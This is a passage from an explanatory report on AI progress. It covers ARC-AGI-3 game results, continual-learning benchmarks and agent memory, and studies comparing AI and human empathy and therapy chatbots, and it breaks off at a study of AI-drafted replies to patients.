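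ARC Prize found that Astra turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the position and planning moves. For cd82, such a rule might be that paint lands on the side the container faces. A rule like this takes up one line, while each screen that led to it takes up thousands of characters, so the rule is much easier to keep in context. The model can also use the rule to test a plan in its reasoning before moving. Opus 5 had shown signs of the same approach in July, when it translated games into algebra and wrote equations for reflections, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

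Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. This figure must either come from the adapter runs or cover only the levels Astra completed. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, but beating the median on 96% of all levels would have put its score above 90% even if it had failed the rest.

Astra learned from less experience than people did, but at far greater expense. The best adapter run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game, while the human testers cost roughly $14 per game, plus $5 for a win. Using fewer actions also doesn't mean using less effort, because the scoring rules don't penalize reasoning. A model can work through hundreds of possibilities before it acts. The human testers could also stop and think, but they had about 20 minutes per game and a reason to move on quickly to the next one.

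### Learning that lasts for one game

Astra worked out the rules of a new game in fewer moves than most successful human players needed. This result is hard to reconcile with Saxena's 2017 complaint that AI needs far more examples than a child does. Astra's training took vast amounts of data, but once trained, it could learn something new from very little data.

Astra learns within its context, and its weights don't change. Once the game ends and the context is cleared, Astra retains nothing it learned about that game, while a person who has played cd82 will probably play it better a week later. ARC Prize calls carrying lessons from one level to the next "continual learning", but that is much less than improving across a long series of separate tasks.

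The games are also far easier to handle than the physical world. They wait for the player to act, so they don't test real-time control, and the model can take as long as it needs to learn during play. They are deterministic, so one careful experiment can establish what a key does. Everything that matters happens on the grid, and the player has only a handful of controls. Moravec's kitchen robot would have none of these advantages. It might hit its elbow on one attempt and miss on the next, and the beef would keep cooking while it worked out what to do.

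It is also unclear how unfamiliar the games were. Each hidden game was new to the models, but the foundation had released three sample games in July 2025, so a company could have known the format and trained its models on thousands of similar games. Anthropic has not explained Opus 5's jump to 30.2%. On Witness, Guanghan Ning's private benchmark of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor than it had on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 did worse than its predecessor on one game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, though his benchmark can't show what data Anthropic used. The same doubt applies to Astra, which came out more than a year after the first sample games.

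If companies did train on similar games, ARC-AGI-3 would fit well with two of the usual explanations of AI progress, that answers can be checked and that attempts are quick to run. A program can check immediately whether a player has won, and the foundation built its game engine to run at 1,000 frames per second or more. A model could practise on one invented game after another, with a clear reward each time, until working out new rules became a familiar task.

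## Learning on the job: the Continual Learning Exam

An AI system that forgets how to play a game loses very little, but forgetting matters much more in a job. An employee who forgot the firm's customers and the day's mistakes every night would never become more useful than on the first day. Two benchmarks published in 2026 are meant to measure whether AI agents get better at work by doing it. The agents improve a little, but only one of the benchmarks can show that learning is the cause.

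### Three ways to keep experience

Because a model's weights normally stay fixed in use, it does not get better with experience on its own. Zhao, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Exam*, describe what would have to happen instead with one equation:

(*θ*ₙ₊₁, *s*ₙ₊₁) = *U*ₙ(*θ*ₙ, *s*ₙ, *e*ₙ)

Here *θ* is the model's weights, *s* is whatever the harness stores outside them, and *e* is new experience. *U* is the procedure that uses the experience to update the weights, the stored material or both.

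The simplest remedy is to keep everything in the context, so that the model has an exact record of its past mistakes. But each reply becomes slower and more expensive as the history grows, and *Less Context, More Accuracy* (2026) reports that accuracy falls as irrelevant material accumulates. This loss is not inevitable. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) padded a model's context to about 790,000 tokens, and its accuracy changed by less than four points. Still, the history of a job that lasts for years will eventually be too long for any context.

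Another remedy is to keep information in an external memory and have the harness put only the relevant parts into the context. *LOCA-bench* (2026) describes a common version in which the model creates, reads, edits and deletes its own memory files. This takes less compute, but the model has to save the right facts and find them again.

*MemAgent* (2025) describes a model that failed to save a fact it needed. The model had to find out where a software engineer's employer had its headquarters. By the time it came across the employer's name, irrelevant notes had nearly filled its memory. It added the name at the end, where the size limit cut it off. Summarising its notes later made room for the second fact it needed, but the name was gone and it answered wrongly. Finding the right memory is also hard. *RaMem* (2026) reports that a memory system's top-ranked memory was related but came from the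 wrong situation in 44% to 54% of test examples, depending on the model.

The remaining option is to update the weights, so that the model no longer has to look anything up. Of the three options, this is the closest to how people learn a skill. But a company that serves millions of customers with one set of weights would have to store separate changes for each customer or risk mixing one customer's secrets into everyone's model. Updating the weights can also damage the model's existing knowledge.

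### Catastrophic forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting is a large loss of earlier abilities caused by later training. Researchers described it in 1989. A network with only two weights is enough to show how it happens.

Suppose a shop uses a network to predict delivery times in days. The prediction is *a* for a domestic order and *a* + *b* for a foreign one. At first the shop sells only abroad, where delivery takes 10 days. Training starts with both weights at zero and raises them equally until each is 5. The shop then begins selling at home, where delivery takes one day, and trains the network on domestic orders alone. Only *a* affects those predictions, so training lowers it from 5 to 1 and leaves *b* at 5. The network now gets domestic orders right but predicts 6 days for foreign ones, which still take 10.

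The network could have learned both facts, since *a* = 1 and *b* = 9 give the right answer every time. Training missed this solution because the new data contained no foreign orders, so nothing penalised the growing error on them. Mixing some old orders in with the new ones, a method called replay, would have fixed the problem. Other methods limit changes to the weights that matter most for old tasks, or freeze the original network and train a small set of extra weights.

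A large language model has billions of weights, and many of them contribute to many abilities, so training that corrects one fault can cause others. A company has to check for new faults after each update, which makes it hard to update the weights after every conversation.

### Notes that get worse with rewriting

Written notes don't change a model's weights, but the notes can deteriorate too. In many memory systems, the model writes general lessons from its experience and revises them after each task. Zhang and colleagues tested this on 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had already solved without notes. They gave it the correct solutions and had it update its notes after every puzzle. After ten rounds it could solve only about half of the same puzzles. When it instead wrote its notes from all the puzzles at once, it still solved every one.

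Nineteen puzzles is a small sample, and the starting score of 100% came from choosing puzzles the model had solved. In a more reliable repeat with 33 puzzles and ten runs, the average success rate fell from 58.5% without notes to 38.5% after ten rounds of updates, a smaller but still large drop.

The model sometimes merged lessons from puzzles that needed different rules, or dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied. If it saw many similar puzzles, its lessons worked for those puzzles but failed on slight variations. In a simulated online shop, one bad note made an agent keep clicking "Next" when it should have clicked "Buy Now", and deleting that note raised the agent's success rate.

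To find out which part of the process did the damage, the team changed what GPT-5.4 could do with its notes.

| How GPT-5.4 kept its experience | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Rewrote old notes | 43.2% |
| Only added notes, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Added and deleted notes but never rewrote them | 64.0% |
| Only added notes, without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
| Kept the full record of each attempt | 76.6% |

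The full records worked best, but they grow without limit, so an agent on a long job will eventually need to summarise them. More capable models have the same problem. When GPT-5.5 had full control over its notes, its score rose from 78% without notes to 80%, then fell to 68% by step 400. Claude Sonnet 5's score rose from 40% to 58%, then fell to 48%, so its notes still helped, but less than before.

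One possible solution is to check notes before trusting them. Fan, Steenhoek and colleagues (2026), in *Holding a Steady Course*, built a system at Microsoft that ties each claim in an agent's notes to evidence from a completed task. The system confirms a claim if later work supports it and hides it if later work contradicts it. This raised Claude Opus 4.6's success rate on 166 tasks from 44.0% to 65.7%, but also raised the cost per task from $0.19 to $0.80. GPT-5.4 gained only 4.2 points. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 37.3% to 28.9%, perhaps because it was worse at interpreting the evidence or applying the notes. The system also relies on automatic checks of which parts of a task succeeded, and much office work has no such checks.

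### Five levels of professional work

The Continual Learning Exam, released in October 2026, tests agents on realistic jobs. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 tasks covering 89 roles, from finance to healthcare. Each task has five levels, and an agent must pass each level to unlock the next.

In one task the agent works for a team whose chip uses an old version of a processor design. It must first list the fixes in newer versions that affect the chip, then use that list to check whether one of the chip's counters can be trusted, and then adapt the fixes to the old design. The last two levels are a security review and a notice to customers about faults in chips already sold. An agent that did careful work at the start has a useful list and working tests for the later levels.

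Zhao and colleagues tested 17 combinations of model and harness. The models' weights stayed fixed, but the harness could carry notes and skills from one task to the next. In one run, agents could submit their work once per level. In a separate run, agents that failed were told which broad category of the marking checklist they had missed, and could revise and resubmit once. The median gain from this feedback and revision was 5.3 percentage points.

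The best system, Claude Opus 5 in the Claude Code harness, cleared 42.2% of levels with one submission and 47.7% with two. It finished all five levels in 28 of the 120 tasks (23.3%). These scores are lower than they would be on an ordinary test because levels an agent never reaches count as failures. With two submissions, Opus 5 reached 378 levels and passed 286 of them (76%).

That 76% also shows how little the feedback helped. With one submission, Opus 5 passed 72% of the levels it reached. If its second tries had been independent of its first, a second submission would have raised this to about 92%. The comparison is rough because the runs did not reach exactly the same levels, but an agent that failed a level usually failed it again.

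Professionals wrote and reviewed the tasks, but Zhao and colleagues do not report how well people would do under the same rules. People might not do well, because a submission has to satisfy every item on its checklist, and a fifth-level checklist has about 37 items on average. Someone who got each item right 99% of the time, with independent errors, would pass a 37-item checklist only 69% of the time. We therefore can't tell from Opus 5's score of 47.7% whether it is better or worse at these jobs than a person.

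Another AI agent marks the submissions, and it agreed with human markers on 96.9% of checklist items. If its errors were spread evenly, a flawless first-level submission would pass only about 55% of the time, since those checklists average 19 items. Opus 5 passed 79% of first levels on a single submission, so the marker is probably more accurate on good work than it is overall.

The larger problem is that the exam doesn't isolate learning. The 5.3-point gain combines the effect of feedback with the benefit of a second try, and it doesn't show whether notes from one task helped with the next. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that measuring this would require another run in which the agent's memory is reset before each task. The harness made a bigger difference than the feedback. With two submissions, six models averaged 28.2% in Hermes-Agent and 16.8% in OpenClaw. Hermes-Agent may have kept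 better notes or just run the tools better.

### Continual Learning Bench: separating learning from ability

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026), an earlier benchmark published in June, does include the missing comparison. It ran each system once with its accumulated experience and once with a fresh start on every problem. The difference in results shows how much the experience helped, however good the model was to begin with.

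The benchmark covers six domains: fixing software, monitoring radio signals, studying a disease, querying a database, playing poker and forecasting sales. Each has a hidden structure that a system can discover only from earlier problems. In the database domain, an agent answers 40 questions about product reviews. Nobody tells it that electronics prices are in cents while other prices are in dollars, or that a column called "vrf" marks verified purchases. It can run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and a correct answer scores higher if the agent used fewer queries. After question 20 the database changes, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

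Asawa and colleagues express the benefit of experience as a share of the room for improvement:

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

On the database questions, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.551 with experience and 0.205 without. Its gain was 0.346 out of a possible 0.795, or about 44%. The table gives some of the average gains across all six domains.

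| How the system kept experience | Model | Gain | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30 |
| Claude Code, which summarises long histories | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $39 |
| Mem0, which retrieves relevant memories | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18 |
| Full history in context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18 |
| Full history in context | Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5% | $50 |
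| Notepad that the model edits | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $32 |
| ACE, which keeps a playbook | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $63 |
| Notepad that the model edits | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14 |

The largest gain, 25.4%, came from simply keeping the full history. Asawa and colleagues conclude that this beats dedicated memory systems. It did beat ACE, the method introduced in *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025), but Mem0 did as well as the full history when both used GPT-5.4. Keeping everything is also easiest on short sequences, and these had 12 to 120 problems.

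A gain of 25.4% is better than it sounds, because nobody could get the maximum on the database questions. That would require answering even the first one without looking at the database. A human baseline would make the number easier to interpret.

Experience clearly helped with radio signals and sales, but the leading system gained little from it in poker, software or the disease studies. In the disease studies, the agent never sees its scores, so it has no easy way to notice a wrong belief. This fits the view that AI learns best where answers can be checked, although the disease data was also full of misleading correlations.

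Experience sometimes made the agents perform worse. Without memory, Sonnet 4.6 won about 317 big blinds (the standard betting unit) over 120 hands of poker, but with its notepad it won only 115. In the sales domain, an agent decided it had overestimated demand for a bed frame in New York and forecast almost no growth for five years. A round later, it decided it had underestimated demand and forecast growth of about 16% a year. It reacted to the latest result instead of combining several years of evidence.

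### Research agents that keep their experience

In November 2026, Qin, Deng and colleagues made the same comparison for machine-learning research in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*. Five agents worked through series of three to five related problems, such as forecasting traffic or finding the equation behind some data, with 30 minutes per problem. One copy of each agent kept its conversation, files and code from earlier problems, while the other started each problem afresh.

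The copies with experience found good solutions sooner. A quarter of the way through the time limit, they led by an average of 24.0 points on a 100-point scale. By the deadline, the lead had shrunk to 1.2 points. The effect of experience on the final score ranged from a loss of 0.9 points for Claude Opus 5 to a gain of 7.6 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and only Sonnet's gain was substantial.

Most of the early lead came from getting started faster. With experience, Sonnet produced its first working solution 8.6 minutes sooner in a 30-minute task. Once the team adjusted for when the first solution arrived and how good it was, no agent kept an advantage, so experience did not make the agents better at improving a solution they already had.

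In another test, some agents received written summaries of earlier experiments on related problems, and others received summaries from unrelated ones. For Sonnet and GPT-5.4, both kinds improved the final result by similar amounts, so the benefit apparently did not depend on the specific lessons.

This study probably understates how much experience helps in a job. Models already know data modelling from training, and the strongest had little left to learn from four earlier problems, whereas an employer's habits and history are not in the training data. Most of the comparisons also rest on a single pair of runs.

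### Is continual learning a bottleneck?

In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) made the best-known case that continual learning is "a huge bottleneck". After spending over a hundred hours building small AI tools to help produce his podcast, he concluded that it was hard to get normal, humanlike work out of language models. He thought this difficulty, rather than overly cautious managers, explained why large companies had not transformed their work with AI.

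By December 2025, Patel expected gradual progress. On the Dwarkesh Podcast site, he predicted that AI companies would release something they called continual learning in 2026 and that it would be a real advance, but that reaching human level might take another five to ten years. According to extracts in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), he also argued that the training companies now fund to teach models particular software will be pointless if models soon learn on the job, and that if they don't, artificial general intelligence is not imminent.

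Others think that existing methods can go a long way. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, a reply to Patel's first essay, thezvi was less sceptical about the pace of progress and argued that once he has figured out how to get AI to do something, the problem stays solved. On this view, a person can do the learning and write the result into the instructions. In *do we need models to be continuous learners?*, khushalm20 summarises a reply by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who suggested that AI may not have to learn the way people do, just as a Boeing 747 doesn't have to fly the way birds do. A reader commenting on the blog Astral Codex Ten suspected that the remaining obstacle was practicality and cost rather than technique.

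Engineers have since tried to show that memory can let models learn on the job. *Less Context, More Accuracy* argues that a few well-chosen memories can produce more accurate answers than the full history. Asawa and colleagues published nearly the opposite result in the same month, so success seems to depend heavily on the memory system and the task.

Frequent retraining is the other substitute. New models now come out every few months, and each can include skills that the last one lacked. This works well for skills that many customers need, such as using a spreadsheet, but much less well for knowledge that only one employer has, unless that employer's records go into the training data.

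Patel is clearly wrong if his claim covers every kind of valuable work. In 2026, AI settled famous open problems in mathematics without learning on the job, because each problem and the relevant theory fit in the context window. His either-or argument is also too stark, since agents can already learn some things from experience, and this hasn't made all advance training pointless.

His case is stronger for jobs that depend on accumulated local knowledge. His forecast of partial progress has held up so far. Zhao and colleagues describe products such as Claude Cowork and Codex that carry memories and skills between tasks, but they do so within procedures that people designed in advance. Experience helps these agents start faster, yet they often draw the wrong lesson from it, and a longer context won't necessarily fix that.

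None of these tests settles how much this limits AI's usefulness, because none keeps an agent in one job for months, when a human employee's experience would matter most. The two benchmarks and Qin's study also kept every model's weights fixed, so they don't measure how well agents would learn if their weights could change.

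## Empathy in written messages

Comforting a stranger in a single message doesn't require remembering earlier conversations, so the poor memory that limits AI agents in long jobs doesn't matter. In 2017 Saxena thought an AI psychiatrist was far off. By 2023 clinicians were rating ChatGPT's answers to patients as more empathic than physicians' answers, and most later studies have had similar results. But readers often rate the same message lower if they believe AI wrote it, and when they can choose who comforts them, they choose a person slightly more often than AI.

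### How large AI's lead is

*AI-Generated Empathy* (Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 23 studies of how people perceive empathy from AI. In the most common design, people and AI systems each write replies to a description of somebody's trouble, and a separate group rates how empathic the replies are. All 19 differences pooled in the review favoured AI, with an average Hedges' *g* of 0.54, according to *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026).

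Hedges' *g* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual ratings vary. If the ratings follow a bell curve, 0.54 means that a randomly chosen AI reply has about a 65% chance of outscoring a randomly chosen human one. AI replies are clearly ahead on average, but the human reply would still score higher in about a third of such pairs.

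AI's lead is larger in medicine. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft et al., 2025) covers 15 studies that compared chatbots with health professionals, and AI scored higher for empathy in 13 of them. The other two were in dermatology. The pooled difference was 0.87, which would give AI a 73% chance of scoring higher in the same comparison.

Part of that lead probably comes from which human replies were used for comparison. The best-known study, by Ayers and colleagues in 2023, took 195 patient questions and physicians' answers to them from an online forum. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* reports that clinicians who didn't know the source rated 45.1% of ChatGPT's answers at least 4 out of 5 for empathy, but only 4.6% of the physicians' answers. A doctor answering strangers online has little reason to spend time on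 sympathy, so the study is weak evidence of how the same doctor treats a patient in person.

*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four experiments with 556 people in total. Readers found AI replies more compassionate than a selection of good replies by ordinary people, and even more compassionate than replies by trained crisis responders.

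In most of this research, the raters are bystanders, who may judge a message differently from the person who needs it. In a 2024 experiment by Yin, Jia and Wakslak, people described a difficult situation of their own and rated a reply to it. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) reports that the AI replies scored higher than the human ones on every measure, including how understood people felt. In September 2026, the Center to Advance Palliative Care's *AI vs. Physician-Generated Empathic Statements in Cancer* reported a study in which people living with cancer preferred AI's empathic statements to those of palliative care physicians.

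### Length, style and practical advice

Length alone did not explain AI's higher empathy scores in a study by Gueorguieva's team, though a long reply can suggest effort. The team had people with a psychology background and three AI models answer the same 101 Reddit posts from people seeking support. The human replies averaged 234 words and scored 3.71 for empathy. GPT-4 Turbo's replies were just as long on average and scored 4.18, while Llama 3.1's averaged 147 words and scored 4.14.

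The team then labelled each phrase with one of ten tactics, such as paraphrasing the person's problem, validating their feelings or giving advice. Most of the AI replies followed one template, which began with paraphrasing and validation, moved on to advice and information, and returned now and then to reassurance. The template matched 83% to 90% of each model's replies, but only 40% of the human ones. In a second sample, with newer models and popular Reddit comments, it matched 60% to 83% of the AI replies and 6% of the comments. About 68% of the Reddit comments mentioned the writer's own experience, which no AI reply in the first sample did.

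A reader who sees only one such reply can't tell that it follows a formula. Someone who confides in a chatbot every evening might notice the formula and tire of it, but ratings of single messages can't measure that.

The psychologist Mark Thornton thinks AI's high ratings come from a kind of averaging. He argues in the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* that a model has learned from many people consoling one another, so its reply resembles a blend of theirs without the clumsy parts. He compares this to a crowd guessing the weight of a cow, where the average guess beats most individual guesses. Averaging would explain both the good ratings and the sameness of the replies, and it fits the explanation based on the supply of data. The replies may also lack personal stories because developers don't want a model to invent a past.

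Psychologists at the universities of Manchester and Durham tried to find out which part of an AI reply makes it effective as emotional support. They ran five experiments with 1,233 people, using GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, according to the University of Manchester's *AI chatbots can be as effective as humans at emotional support* (2026). The situations were everyday, such as missing a promotion or coming home to an untidy shared house.

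In one experiment, 390 people imagined a situation involving anger, fear or sadness and read a reply without being told who wrote it. They rated the AI messages as more supportive than the human ones for anger and fear, but there was no reliable difference for sadness. The effects on mood were less consistent. In the fear scenario, AI messages made people calmer than human messages did, but did not reduce fear any further, two of the researchers write in CNA's *AI can be more comforting than a person*.

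The team then tested whether specific suggestions or validation explained AI's lead. Suggestions that the person could act on, such as a breathing technique or a next step, made messages more comforting whether a person or AI wrote them. When the human messages contained comparable suggestions, readers found them just as supportive as AI's. Validation, such as telling someone you understand why they feel sad, did not account for the lead.

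The result for suggestions is more convincing than the one for validation. An earlier version of the paper, *A Digital Shoulder to Cry On*, reports only 196 participants in the validation experiment, so the experiment could easily have missed a small effect. The researchers also cite a 2024 study in which too many suggestions made people feel less heard, so they recommend asking first whether the person wants advice.

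Most of this research used models from 2024 and early 2025, so the exact figures may not apply to current models. Style can change a lot between versions. GPT-4 Turbo gave advice in 96% of its replies in Gueorguieva's first sample, while GPT-4o did so in 55% in the second. The comparison is rough because the second sample used different posts and an AI model did the labelling.

### Judging empathy and reading feelings

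A model could write warm replies without being able to tell a warm reply from a cold one. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) tested how well models judge replies, using 200 text conversations in which one person shares a problem and another tries to help. Three communication experts, a group of online workers with little or no training, and three AI models rated the helper's replies on 21 scales, such as how far the helper encouraged the other person to say more.

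The team measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Large disagreements lower it more than small ones. The three models gave similar ratings, so the main comparison uses only Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| What the raters judged | Experts with one another | Gemini with experts | Online workers with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging the person to say more | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
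| Giving practical advice | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Making the person feel understood | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Dismissing the person's emotions | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Median of all 21 scales | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

(Kumar and colleagues' discussion gives 0.20 for the last figure, but their detailed results give 0.33.)

Gemini's median is slightly higher than the experts' own, but this doesn't make Gemini a better judge, because the team compared it with the median of three experts' ratings, which is steadier than any single expert's. Gemini was also poor at detecting dismissive replies, which are arguably the most important thing to catch. In one conversation, a helper replied to someone's problem by saying that everyone wishes things were different. The experts considered this dismissive because it treated a personal problem as something that happens to everybody. One online worker agreed,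 but another thought it validated the person's feelings.

The online workers gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 scales. Untrained people also supply many of the ratings in comparisons of AI and human replies, but their leniency doesn't seem to be the only reason AI does well. Clinicians also favoured ChatGPT in the Ayers study. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, licensed mental health clinicians who didn't know the source rated AI's psychological advice in Swedish as comparable to or better than the experts' advice.

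The experts may not be the right standard. For some of the conversations, the people who had asked for support also rated the replies. On six of the scales, their ratings agreed more closely with the online workers' (0.33) than with the experts' (0.11). Kumar and colleagues suspect that the support seekers and the online workers were both being generous. Another possibility is that professional standards don't fully capture what people find comforting.

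Judging a reply is also different from working out what someone feels. *Not As Good as You Think?* describes how psychologists usually test the second skill, called empathic accuracy. A person talks on camera, then watches the recording and rates how they felt at each moment, from extremely negative to extremely positive. An observer watches the same video and rates how the speaker seems to feel. The observer's score is the correlation between the two sets of ratings, averaged over two-second steps.

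None of the comparisons of AI and people described here used this test. They all used text, in which the person has usually already put much of the feeling into words. A test of naming the emotion in a face or voice would also be a poor substitute. *Emotion recognition accuracy only weakly predicts empathic accuracy* (Flykt, Dewari and colleagues, 2023) tested 101 people and found that those who were good at recognising expressions were barely better at working out a speaker's unspoken feelings. Success with written messages is therefore weak evidence that Yamakawa's childcare AI is any closer.

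Williams and Rosman (2025), in *Heartificial Intelligence*, gave language models standard psychological tests of empathy. The models did well at understanding people's thoughts and emotions but scored lower than humans at sharing those emotions. The lower score is hard to interpret because a model's answers about sharing feelings are poor evidence of whether it shares them.

### The same words with a different label

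To measure the effect of believing that AI wrote a message, researchers have to keep the message the same and change only what they tell the reader. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin et al., 2025) reports nine studies that did this with 6,282 people. Each participant described a personal emotional experience and received a reply written by AI, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written it.

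People who believed a person had written the reply found it more empathic and supportive, and it left them with more positive feelings and fewer negative ones. Participants who suspected that the supposed human had used AI gave lower ratings, even though nobody had suggested it to them.

Whether a reply was labeled as human or AI mattered most when it expressed shared feelings or care for the person. In the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, replies that only showed understanding got almost the same ratings under either label. This makes sense if people accept that a machine can understand a situation but doubt that it can care.

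Other experiments found a weaker effect. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026) used 50 pieces of relationship advice by people and 50 by GPT-4, selected for sounding the most human. In the first of two experiments, 641 participants rated the advice. They were told that a person wrote it, that AI wrote it, or nothing about the author. Whatever the label, they rated GPT-4's advice higher for overall quality, for detecting how the advisee felt and for wanting to help. They did not rate it higher on whether the author seemed to have felt something similar.

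Festor and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of the label. But GPT-4's advice averaged 4.13 out of 5 for quality when labelled as human and 3.91 when labelled as AI. This 0.22 drop is half the gap between GPT-4's advice and the human advice. It matches the direction of Rubin's result, so the two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions do.

The reader's role may explain much of the remaining difference, since people may care more about who is comforting them when the trouble is their own. Rubin's participants had just shared something personal, while Festor's judged advice meant for somebody else. Ovsyannikova's readers were also bystanders, and they still preferred the AI replies when they knew the source. In the Manchester and Durham experiments, people only imagined being upset. Many guessed correctly that AI had written the message, and it still helped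 them.

### Choosing between a person and AI

People usually know whether they are writing to a person or a chatbot, and they choose between them. Wenger and colleagues gave participants this choice in four studies. Participants read about a situation and imagined themselves in it, such as arriving to tell their father how much they care and finding that he has died in his sleep. They then picked one of two decks of cards, marked "HUMAN" and "AI", read a reply that actually came from that source, and rated it. GPT-4o wrote the AI replies.

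Participants made 20 of these choices in each of the first two studies and 16 in the third. In the fourth study, they described six situations from their own lives and chose a source for each. They later received up to two replies, one from each source they had chosen.

| Participants | Who wrote the human replies | Human chosen | AI's lead in ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 152 adults online | Five student research assistants | 57.1% | 0.89 |
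| 196 students | Five student research assistants | 57.8% | 0.83 |
| 195 students | Crisis responders and selected good writers | 62.1% | 0.18 |
| 148 adults online, with their own situations | Strangers online, one reply each | 58.4% | 0.26 |

The lead is measured in points on a seven-point scale. The first study's figure combines several ratings, including how connected people felt to the writer, while the other studies' figures cover only how empathic the reply was.

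The preference for people was consistent but mild, and between 11% and 26% of participants, depending on the study, chose AI most of the time. The decks may understate the preference, because someone who wanted human comfort could still try the AI deck out of curiosity without losing anything. But the preference was hardly stronger in the fourth study, where people had only six choices and the situations were real. C. Daryl Cameron, one of the researchers, says in Penn State's *Why do people prefer human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher?* (2026) that frequent users of AI were no more willing than others to choose it.

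Wenger and colleagues call this combination of choices and ratings a paradox, but it is one only if people choose a source for the quality of its writing. Some of Rubin's experiments suggest they want something else. Many participants chose to wait for a human reply rather than get an AI reply at once. Some waited just to have a person read what they had written, knowing they would get no answer.

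The table also shows how much AI's lead depends on the human replies it is compared with. In the first two studies, each research assistant had to write 40 replies to imaginary people, and fatigue may have made those replies less empathetic. The third study used human replies selected for quality, and AI's lead fell by more than three-quarters. That study also used different situations, half of them happy, so better human writing may not explain the whole drop.

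In the fourth study, participants chose which of their troubles to take to AI and which to a person, so the two sets of ratings are about different situations. The comparison also excludes anyone who always chose the same source, which leaves 119 people. The study is still useful evidence that AI's lead doesn't depend on imaginary troubles, but the size of the lead is uncertain.

Participants in all four studies thought the AI replies had taken more effort to write than the human ones. This is odd, since a machine makes no emotional effort to empathize. Participants may have been answering as if a person had written the text. Replies that seemed to take more effort also seemed more empathic, especially when a person had written them, so the gap in perceived empathy between human and AI replies was smaller among those that seemed to take the most effort. These are correlations, and the quality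 of a reply might have affected how much effort it seemed to take.

None of these experiments compared AI with a friend. The human writers were strangers who, like the AI, knew the person only from a short description. A friend may write a worse message but remember the last time this happened, and can visit afterwards. Cameron thinks people might accept less skilful empathy from someone who knows them well.

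Joshua Wenger suggests that AI may be most valuable when nobody else is available, such as late at night. The right comparison would then be between an AI reply and no reply, which a choice between two decks can't test.

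## Support over many conversations: therapy chatbots and companions

A single comforting message is the easiest kind of support to write, because the person has already described the problem and nobody checks a month later whether the reply helped. Supporting someone for weeks requires finding out what is wrong, noticing whether earlier advice worked and sometimes saying unwelcome things. Saxena's AI psychiatrist would have to do all of this. Chatbots stay warm in longer exchanges, but they are worse at asking questions and adapting to the individual. Trials have had mixed results on whether people get better.

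### A chatbot rated as a therapist

Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) is a structured treatment that helps people notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. Researchers rate how well therapists deliver it on the Cognitive Therapy Scale, which goes up to 66 points and on which a score of 40 counts as competent. The scale covers general skills, such as showing warmth and understanding, and technique, such as identifying the belief behind a problem and asking questions that lead the client to re-examine it.

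Arthur Bran Herbener of Aarhus University and colleagues applied the scale to a chatbot in *Exploring the therapeutic competencies of large language models*. Their 65 participants were students with mild or moderate problems, such as nervousness about presentations, and each had one 30-minute text session. Dolan (2026) reports in *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* that a second AI model tracked the conversation and the time, and moved the chatbot from one stage of the session to the next. Trained graduate students then rated the transcripts.

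The chatbot averaged 38.1 points and reached 40 in 30 of the 65 sessions. It beat human therapists on general skills, including empathy, but did worse on technique. It often missed the key belief and did not reliably adapt its methods to the person.

Human therapists scored only slightly higher, averaging 40.3 points in earlier studies, barely above the threshold. Therapists in the six best-conducted studies did not differ significantly from the chatbot, and those in five medium-quality studies scored about half a standard deviation below it. The therapists' overall lead must therefore come mainly from the remaining studies, which were presumably the weakest.

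The comparison is still rough because the raters knew they were grading AI and had only text, although the scale was designed for recordings in which tone of voice counts. The therapists in the earlier studies also saw different clients. *Human Therapist Outperforms AI at Delivering CBT* (Psychiatric News, 2025) reports that a human therapist also scored consistently better than ChatGPT in a direct comparison of CBT by text. That therapist was a psychiatrist experienced in CBT, which is a higher standard than the average therapist.

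### Diagnosing before asking

Models show a similar weakness when they draft doctors' replies to patients. In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) collected 146,000 exchanges between patients and clinicians from a hospital's messaging system. They used nearly all of them for training and tested six models on sets of 100 to 300 messages. Each model received a patient's message and a summary of the medical record, then drafted a reply for a clinician to edit.

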